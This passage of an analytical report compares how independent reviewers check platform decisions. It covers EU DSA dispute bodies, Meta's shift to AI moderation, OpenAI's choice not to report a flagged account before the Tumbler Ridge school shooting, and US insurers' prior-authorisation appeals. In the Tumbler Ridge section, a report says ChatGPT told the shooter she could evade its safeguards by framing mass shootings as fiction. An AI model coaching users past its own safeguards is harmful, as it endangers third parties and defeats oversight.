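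Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre could examine the disputed material in 2,907 of its decisions, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those (59%). In the other 7,378 decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the material.

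| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

### Why 59% and 30% are not comparable

A reversal rate twice as high does not mean that outsiders find twice as many mistakes as employees do. In an invented example, 1,000 people complain to a platform about removals, and its reviewers reverse 300 of them, all rightly. Of the 700 users whose complaints fail, 20 go to an outside body, which never makes a mistake and rules in favor of 12. The reversal rate is 30% inside the platform and 60% outside, although the platform's reviewers found 300 mistakes and the outside body found 12.

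Those rates could come from a platform with fairly good reviewers or from one with poor reviewers. In the first case, 400 of the 1,000 removals might have been wrong, with reviewers missing only 100 of them and users with a strong case being much more likely to persist. In the second, 720 might have been wrong, with reviewers missing 420, more than four times as many, and the 20 users who persisted being typical of the 700.

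The real figures are even harder to interpret because the two routes handle different disputes. The Commission describes the 165 million as decisions affecting users' own content or accounts, whereas almost three-quarters of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe examined were about other people's posts that a platform had left up. About half of all the cases it examined were reports of hate speech.

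Three campaign groups that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre saw the material, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of them. Their staff report hate speech professionally and probably know which posts break a platform's rules. Without their cases, the Centre's overall overturn rate would have been about 54%.

A closer comparison uses only removals. Users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, and 35% of the challenges succeeded, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. The Centre's rate for removals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok was 52%. This narrows the gap from 29 percentage points to 17, and users' decisions about whether to persist could explain none, some or all of the remaining gap.

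The 35% rate for suspended accounts has a different weakness, because the platforms under review, as well as users, affect which cases are counted. Platforms supplied the relevant post in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and nobody outside the platforms knows how those cases differ from the rest. The rate might mean that platforms take more care before they ban someone. But if they find it easier to produce posts that plainly broke the rules, their suspensions will look more accurate than they are.

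### Decisions without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed material within 30 days. Defaults made up 72% of its decisions. Including defaults, users won 88% of the time, but in most of those cases no outsider had judged the platform's decision.

Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta sent the requested material in fewer than 100, although the Centre asks only for the last post that led to a suspension. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post, and sometimes send the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little use. The user then gets a favourable ruling that does not address whether the ban was justified, and often still has no account.

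The Centre has less trouble reviewing content that a platform left up, because it can often open the post through a link from the user. This is why most of the cases it has examined are of this kind. External review under the DSA works better when the evidence is public than when only the firm holds it.

Some of the delay may be technical. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, notes that some platforms struggle to trace a single moderation decision through their own systems. It also cites RTR, an Austrian dispute body, which reported that a complicated platform sign-up process had hindered co-operation in about 44% of admissible cases. These problems can arise without any intent to obstruct, but the platform decides how much to spend on fixing them and has little to gain from making its decisions easier to overrule.

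Meta's reviewer would therefore have had the knife-maker's photograph without her explanation, while the outside reviewer might have her explanation but not the photograph.

Between November 2024 and August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube but could decide only 29, because YouTube had sent it nothing, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). A spokesperson for YouTube, which Google owns, replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing user data, Columbia Gorge News reported. YouTube added that it had its own appeals system.

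The privacy objection is reasonable for some disputes. A removed video may show people who never agreed to let an outside reviewer watch it, and a user may complain about a post that someone else shared with a small group. The objection is weaker when the person who made the video requests the review. YouTube and the Centre later reached a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first material. They still disagree about comments under videos, which YouTube says the DSA does not cover.

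### Rulings that platforms can ignore

A dispute body can only recommend an outcome, even when it has seen all the evidence. Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Out-of-court dispute settlement*, requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith but denies the bodies the power to impose a settlement.

The best figures on what platforms do after an outside body's decision come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder and colleagues, who summarise the figures, have an interest in the subject because they work for either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and compliance advice. User Rights asks platforms in a standard way whether they have followed its decisions. Across all platforms, content ended up as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

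This measure gives platforms higher scores than a simple compliance rate would, because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. A second measure is the share of cases in which complainants got what they had asked for, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. It gives lower scores than a compliance rate would, because it also counts complaints that deserved to fail. On either measure, the gap between TikTok and Meta is too large to be explained by how the rates are calculated.

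The more likely cause of the contrast is that TikTok co-operated and Meta mostly did not, although their disputes may also have differed. A difference in the reviewers' independence cannot explain it, because both companies faced the same reviewers under the same law. Like Ofqual's advisory group, User Rights has only as much influence as the firm allows.

Among User Rights' decisions on restricted content where it had expected the platform to supply the material, 66% rested on missing information, and almost all of those went to the complainant. Restoring every such post would put some harmful ones back online, so Meta could object with some justification to restoring a post merely because a deadline passed. But the platforms failed to supply the information, and they could solve most of the problem by sending it.

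Appeals Centre Europe has less complete data on compliance. It made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate speech organisations, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In March 2026 another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist Instagram comments posted around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time of its report, the Centre had found against Meta in all 20 cases it had examined, and several of the comments were still online.

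When User Rights opens a case, it sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately, before User Rights rules. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, with more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The platform still made the final decision in these cases, but it knew that an outside body would otherwise review them.

### Patterns across many cases

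Supporters of in-house review argue that an outsider who sees one case will miss a fault that affects thousands. Dispute bodies partly avoid this problem because organisations send them cases in bulk. digiQ, a Slovak association that works on online safety, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ disputes it could examine. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed.

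digiQ chose the posts, so 84% is not an error rate, but it is still a good reason for a platform to test its Slovak filter. The Centre passed examples like these to the European Commission for a report on risks across the platforms. It does not comment on general policy in its rulings, however, and it cannot adjust a filter. Meta's engineers can do that, if someone at Meta reads the rulings and tells them.

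Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the rulings to recalibrate their systems and retrain moderators, and would then pay for fewer disputes. That saving is a weak incentive at present. Dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while users had challenged 16 million removals internally in the previous six months. That is about one outside dispute for every 9,000 internal challenges. Even if each dispute cost a platform €200, the expense would be roughly two cents per internal challenge. But the number of disputes is rising quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025.

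### Users choose the body and platforms pay

Dispute bodies have incentives of their own. Under Article 21, the user picks the body and pays nothing or a nominal amount, whatever the outcome. The platform pays all the fees if the user wins, and normally cannot recover its costs from the user if the user loses.

This reverses the incentive in Gujarat's old audit system. A reputation for siding with users could bring an appeal body more cases, and the platform would have to pay for them without being able to choose another body. A user with a weak complaint has an incentive to try the body that rules against platforms most often.

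To guard against this, the law requires a body to be financially independent of both platforms and users. Its members' pay may not depend on the outcome of a case, and its fees may not exceed its costs. A national regulator certifies the body for up to five years at a time and must withdraw the certificate if it stops meeting the conditions. The cap on fees prevents a body from profiting on each case, but more cases can still mean more staff, better-paid managers and a stronger claim to public attention.

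Appeals Centre Europe does not side with users automatically. It upheld the platform's decision in 214 of 310 disputes about alleged misinformation that the platform had left up, and in all 19 about restricted goods. These figures would not reveal a slight bias towards users in close cases, and neither would comparing success rates between bodies. User Rights found against platforms in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on their merits, a higher rate than the Centre's, but it covers different platforms and also considers whether content is illegal, which the Centre does not. A regulator could learn more by sending the same files to several bodies without telling them that it was doing so.

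The Centre's early funding could pull it in the opposite direction. The Centre began with a grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The encyclopedia article *Digital Services Act* identifies the source as the Oversight Board Trust, which finances the board that Meta created to review some of its moderation decisions. Nothing in the Centre's results suggests that it favours Meta. In disputes about content left up, it overturned the decisions of Meta's Instagram in 71% of cases, a higher rate than for any other platform.

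Outside appeal bodies do fairly well on three of the five parts of independence, because a platform cannot choose its reviewer, dismiss her or tie her pay to her ruling. The platform still controls the other two parts, the information the reviewer gets and the final decision, which cause most of the problems.

### Meta replaces moderators with AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Those vendors include Accenture, whose moderators review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). These moderators count as in-house reviewers in this comparison because they work under Meta's direction.

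*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times article, says that AI would take over more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, which differs from replacing 90% of the staff. The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

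Meta's early tests gave it some grounds for using its new AI systems. One system caught twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. This wider coverage could help with hate speech in Slovak more than any appeal body can.

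Employees described a less orderly change. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, some told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" remained, a few with half their former staff. They said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that the teams no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a complicated case, even for people who knew somebody at Meta.

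Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. It also said users could still appeal.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Average results can improve while results get worse for satire or for a language with few speakers, and the employees were talking mostly about the difficult cases that people used to settle. Their accounts are anecdotes from people whose colleagues were losing their jobs, so they cannot show how common the failures are. But Meta's averages do not refute the complaint that the remaining 870 users have fewer people to turn to.

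The March announcement said people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It did not mention appeals about a single post. Under Griffin and Stallman's reading of Article 20, Meta could let AI decide the knife-maker's complaint as long as qualified staff supervised the system. The AI might then mistake her knife for a weapon again, especially if the same model handled both the original decision and the complaint.

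Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. As fewer people decide appeals, Meta will have fewer new human judgements to correct the models with. Rulings from dispute bodies could supply some. But someone at Meta has to find the disputed post, send it to the body in Dublin or Berlin and act on the ruling, which may be harder for smaller teams.

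## Violent threats in chatbot conversations: who decides whether to tell the police

Meta loses almost nothing when it restores a photograph of a knife, but a chatbot company has more at stake when it decides whether to report a user to the police. A report exposes private conversations and may bring bad publicity, while a stranger may die if the company doesn't report. Unusual detail has become public about one such decision, which concerned a ChatGPT account whose owner later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

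### The flag, the ban and the second account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged the account, and the company passed it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case called for a report to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police.

The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and young half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The attack injured another 25 people, according to WFTV's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after police released her name.

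The system and the reviewers at least partly caught the danger, but nobody reported it to the police, and the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. A referral might not have prevented the shooting either, because the police would have had to take the threat seriously, find legal grounds to act, and remain concerned about her for almost eight months.

### OpenAI's account

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. She said that OpenAI, based on what it could see in June 2025, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

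*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, which represents the victims, quotes OpenAI as saying that the old threshold required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A person who spends months thinking about an attack may be dangerous without being about to act, so a reviewer who took "imminent" literally could have closed the file in good faith.

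### The lawsuits' account

The victims and their families, however, say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, concluded that they posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint as saying that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it.

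The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it from first-hand knowledge. British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province names Altman and other leaders, and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If the lawsuits all depend on the same few insiders, there is less independent evidence than the number of lawsuits suggests.

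### OpenAI's denial

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him instead, and that political and public relations considerations played no part in the decision.

In the statements that Bond and Claims Journal (2026) quote, Kwon is firm about Lehane but does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral or whether someone else turned them down. Those two questions matter more to the reviewers' independence than which executive was involved.

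### The five parts of independence

| Part of independence | OpenAI's account | The lawsuits' account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | OpenAI pays the investigators | The same |
| Job security | They work under the chief strategy officer | They work for executives who can reject their advice |
| Selection | OpenAI hires them, and its system picks the accounts they see | The same |
| Information | They saw no credible and imminent planning | They saw enough to recommend a referral |
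| Final decision | Teams under Kwon define the standards and apply them | The global affairs team decided and Altman approved |

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its reviewers had little independence. The company employed them, set the threshold for telling the police and made the final decision. Reporting to a chief strategy officer is probably better than reporting to the head of public relations, whose job is to protect the company's image. But the chief strategy officer is also a senior executive, whereas internal auditors answer to the board.

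The remedy depends on which account is right. If the lawsuits are right, the investigators judged the case well and someone with a stake in the answer overruled them, much as the claims manager overruled the insurer's reviewer. OpenAI could prevent that by letting investigators make referrals without an executive's approval. If OpenAI is right, that change would have made no difference, because the investigators were applying a threshold that was too strict. An outsider bound by the same threshold would probably not have referred the case either. The remedy would then be for someone outside the company to set or check the threshold.

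Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, blames the concentration of authority over safety in the company. Marple told NPR that Tumbler Ridge clearly demonstrated the resulting "moral hazard", the tendency to take more risks when others bear the cost (Michigan Public, 2026). Marple knows how the team worked but already had a low opinion of the company, and working there in 2024 gave no first-hand knowledge of a decision made in June 2025.

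One case is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI gets these decisions wrong. People know about this account because its owner killed eight people. They do not hear about banned users who never hurt anyone, and may not hear about referrals that stopped an attack. Estimating the error rate would require an independent check of a random sample of closed files, as with the insurer's refusals.

### The case against reporting more users

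The reviewers had to decide whether to tell the police without knowing what would happen, which made the decision harder than it looks in hindsight. People use chatbots to write crime novels, make dark jokes and describe violent thoughts that frighten them. Some would stop talking about such thoughts if they expected a police visit, and a few of them might have accepted help. O'Leary stresses the privacy of the vast majority of users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

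According to Edelson PC, OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. For someone in a mental health crisis, an encounter with armed police can end in injury or death. A record of the report could also affect an innocent person for years.

The Tumbler Ridge case complicates these arguments because the shooter belonged to the group that OpenAI wanted to protect from unnecessary police visits. In a December ruling on the lawsuits, the judge said she had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told her she could get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, a reviewer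 can't safely dismiss a conversation just because it is labelled as fiction, although most such conversations are harmless.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows why a lower threshold affects so many innocent people. Suppose a chatbot company's system flags 50,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 50 of their owners will attack someone unless the police intervene, while the other 49,950 will not attack anyone.

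Lowering a strict threshold raises the share of the future attackers whom reviewers refer from 40% to 80%, and the share of everyone else they refer from 0.2% to 4%.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 20 | 40 |
| Future attackers missed | 30 | 10 |
| Innocent users reported | About 100 | About 2,000 |
| Reports that are right | 1 in 6 | 1 in 51 |

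With the lower threshold, reviewers find 20 more attackers but also report about 1,900 more innocent people, or 95 for each extra attacker. This happens even though reviewers judge 96% of innocent users correctly, because innocent users outnumber attackers by almost a thousand to one.

Whether that many false reports are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and how often the police can prevent an attack. If a mistaken referral costs an innocent person €20,000, as in the marketplace example, 95 of them cost €1.9 million. If the police stop half of the attackers reported to them, each attack prevented costs €3.8 million. Many people would accept that to save a life. But if only five of the 50,000 users were dangerous, each attack prevented would cost about €38 million.

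A company can also improve the trade-off by making its reviewers better at telling attackers from innocent users. Suppose specialists with more time and the full conversation history still referred 80% of the attackers but only 1% of the innocent users. They would report about 500 innocent people instead of 2,000. Compared with the strict threshold, that is 20 more innocent people reported for each additional attacker. This supports the view that time and information matter whoever employs the reviewer.

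The company decides how much specialist time to pay for and where to set the threshold for reporting, but it bears only part of the harm from reporting too few people or too many. Before Tumbler Ridge, a chatbot company might have worried mostly about users' trust and so reported too few. With dozens of lawsuits over a missed referral, it might now report too many, as banks do in Takáts's model when fines are excessive.

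### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible. According to O'Leary, they now recognise that a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help the company assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated system flags an account. These checks could matter as much as the new criteria, because human reviewers never see an account that the system fails to flag.

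These changes leave the final decision with OpenAI. The outside experts may improve its judgement, but if they can only advise, the company can ignore them. A direct line to the police speeds up a referral only after OpenAI has decided to make one.

O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had rechecked accounts banned under the old threshold. If the more flexible criteria were already in use before February, rechecking those accounts might have led investigators back to this one.

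The letter describes the criteria but does not identify who makes the final decision on a referral. Kwon revealed part of the reporting line only when answering the lawsuits. To compare OpenAI with other AI developers, outsiders would need each company to publish the job title of the person who makes the final decision, how often that person rejects a reviewer's recommendation, and how many users the company refers.

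### Is there a duty to report?

The law requires banks to report suspicious customers to the state. Marple told Bond that governments have instead let AI companies regulate themselves, without requiring them to report violent threats. The legal blogger kylaleelawyer writes in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, has called for a provincial law to make such reports mandatory. The Canadian government has introduced an online harms bill that touches on chatbots.

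The EU goes further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to alert the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot, and the Act does not protect people in Canada.

Without a specific reporting law, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that OpenAI's ordinary duty to take care included warning the police. OpenAI has already argued in a separate case, about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

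A law requiring threats to be reported to the police would give the company less freedom to stay silent for its own benefit, but someone would still have to decide which conversations count as threats.

### What the plaintiffs want

Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter critically injured, is the plaintiff in one of seven lawsuits filed in April. Her suit seeks damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to keep users off ChatGPT once it has deactivated their accounts for violent misuse. It also seeks to require the company to alert the police when its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence", WFTV reports.

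The second order could remove much of the human judgement, depending on how a court worded it. If it covered every account the automated system flagged, the company in the example would have to report 50,000 people a year. OpenAI's employees would still decide who was dangerous if the order covered only users whom a reviewer considered dangerous.

British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants damages to help pay for the town's recovery and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It has a legal reason to sue over its own costs, because its Family Compensation Act sharply limits what can be recovered when a child is killed, as kylaleelawyer explains. That limit also weakens the financial pressure on a firm to prevent such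 deaths, at least where British Columbia's law applies.

### Where the cases stand

In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. One of its reasons was that the witnesses and records are in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That is true of evidence about the shooter, the school and the police, but evidence about who made the referral decision is more likely to be at OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

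The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation and called that decision inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for details of its policies and its interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so even if the commissioner wins, it may not explain how OpenAI decided whether to tell the police.

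The plaintiffs have had more success. On 3 December Judge Corley of the federal court in California refused OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's chat logs secret. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that the company had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties may propose to file under seal.

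The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. If the logs include the conversations that OpenAI flagged in June 2025, outsiders can judge whether the threat looked credible and imminent. They would need OpenAI's internal messages or testimony from the people involved to learn whether investigators recommended a referral and who rejected it.

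## Medical review: doctors paid by the insurer or by the AI company

Medical review is a good place to look for signs that a firm's own doctors will decide against the firm. A health insurer that refuses a treatment saves roughly what the treatment costs, while a chatbot company can hardly estimate what it gains by not reporting a user. American insurers also have to publish how often they refuse care and how often patients appeal and win.

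### From a doctor's request to an outside reviewer

Many US insurers require prior authorisation for expensive care, which means the patient needs the insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that patients do not need, and they increasingly use software to sort the requests. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorisation.

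Suppose an 80-year-old woman has broken her hip, and her hospital asks her insurer to pay for three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which offers short-term nursing and therapy. The insurer's software compares her records with the insurer's coverage rules. If she clearly meets them, the software may approve the request at once. Otherwise it summarises the file and flags the request for a person to review. A doctor who works for the insurer, often called a medical director, usually makes any decision to refuse.

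If the medical director refuses, the patient or her doctor can appeal to the insurer. What happens after that depends on her insurance. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private plans to cover them. When one of these plans upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, even if the patient doesn't know the reviewer exists.

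The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, picks the outside reviewer. C2C Innovative Solutions took over the work from Maximus on 1 May 2026, according to CMS's *Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE) Contract Award and Transition Notification* (2026). If C2C also refuses, the patient can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, as CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains.

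A younger patient with insurance from an Affordable Care Act marketplace would have to request the outside review herself. The reviewer then has up to 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case, according to HealthCare.gov's *External Review*.

Patients can easily miss the option to request an outside review. ProPublica describes a couple whose insurer, Highmark Blue Cross Blue Shield, repeatedly refused to pay for psychiatric care, even after the husband had attempted suicide twice in 11 days. The instructions for requesting a review were on page seven of one of the refusal letters. The couple followed them, and a doctor in Ohio who reviewed cases as a side job reversed the refusal.

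### The insurer's own doctors

A medical director on a fixed salary earns nothing extra by refusing care, but the insurer that employs her does. The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a set amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. The US health department's inspector general warns in *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (HHS OIG, 2023) that such payments can tempt insurers to refuse care they should cover.

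Mello and colleagues use the phrase "toothless human-in-the-loop" for medical reviews that satisfy the law without being thorough. They say this could happen if an AI-written summary suggests the "right" answer before the doctor has read anything else, or if the insurer presses its doctors to follow the AI's recommendations. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), an article by the same researchers adds that insurers' reviewers may lack time, expertise and incentives. These are mostly concerns rather than measured effects. Mello says insurers complain of being vilified but have not released the data that would support their side.

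One of their proposals would limit the conflict of interest without changing who employs the doctor. Insurers would use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and a doctor would assess the rest without an AI summary or recommendation. Because insurers approve most requests anyway, the software could still save a lot of work. The software's mistakes would cost the insurer money, so the insurer would have a reason to find them.

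Some insurers hand the first decision to a contractor. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. Half of the requests went to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for companies that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, so contractors as a group were not clearly harsher than employees. NaviHealth's rate might have been higher because companies sent it requests for different kinds of patients.

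### How often patients appeal and win

KFF, a health research organisation, analysed the 2024 figures for both types of insurance in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The marketplace figures cover in-network claims (bills from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer) in the states that use the federal website, HealthCare.gov.

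| | Medicare Advantage | ACA marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer decided | Requests before treatment | Bills after treatment |
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denied, fully or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Denials appealed to the insurer | 11.5% | Under 1% |
| Appeals in which the insurer changed its decision | 80.7% | About 34% |
| Upheld denials that went to an outside reviewer | All, automatically | About 4% |

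Patients appealed about 115 of every 1,000 denials by Medicare Advantage plans, and the plans reversed about 93 of those, at least in part. About 885 denials were never appealed. A plan could therefore deny care too readily, reverse every denial that was appealed, and still save money on most of its mistakes. Its very high reversal rate might also look like proof that its appeals doctors were fair.

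A 2022 report by the inspector general provides an estimate of the error rate. The inspector general's own doctors reviewed requests that Medicare Advantage plans had denied and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below the 80.7% reversal rate on appeal, which would make sense if patients with good cases appeal more often and send in documents that were missing the first time.

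If 13% of denials were still wrong in 2024, that would be about 130 of the 1,000. Even if all 93 reversals corrected real mistakes, the plans would have left 37 wrong denials in place, or about 150,000 nationwide. The outside reviewer would have seen few of these, because automatic review starts only after the patient has appealed to the plan.

A reversal can also come too late to help much. Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing-facility care typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited at least ten, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing homes, which lose business when insurers refuse to cover care, but it took the figures from the inspector general. The woman with the broken hip would probably spend those days in a hospital bed, without the therapy she needed.

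### Why Medicare Advantage plans reverse so many of their own denials

Medicare Advantage plans reversed their denials in four out of five appeals, while marketplace insurers upheld theirs in two out of three. Part of the difference is that the two groups were reviewing different kinds of decisions. Marketplace insurers cited a lack of medical necessity for only 5% of the denials in the table, and administrative reasons, such as a duplicate or late claim, for 25%. A surgeon's letter can persuade an insurer that a patient needs an operation, but it doesn't address a denial for filing late.

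Since March 2026, insurers have had to publish figures that allow a fairer comparison. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage and 43% in the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The gap is then 24 percentage points instead of 47. (The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.)

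The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review could explain some of the remaining difference. A plan that knows an outsider will read every refusal it upholds has a reason to review the case carefully first. Private plans in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, also receive a fixed payment per member, but their upheld denials do not go to an outside doctor automatically. They reversed 47%, much closer to the marketplace rate than to the Medicare Advantage rate.

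The explanation does not fit every insurer. Centene fits, since it reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in the marketplace. However, UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic review, and Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage despite automatic review.

Denial and reversal rates also vary by type of care. The plans in the inspector general's study reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, compared with 80.7% for all kinds of care in 2024. Automatic review covers all of these appeals, so it cannot explain the difference. Plans also deny the most expensive care after a hospital stay more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that they denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, but 12%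 for skilled nursing facilities.

This pattern of refusing the most expensive care most often could mean that the insurer is protecting its profits, or that hospitals often request the most intensive care when a nursing facility would do. Doctors with no stake in the result would have to recheck a sample of each kind of denial to tell these explanations apart.

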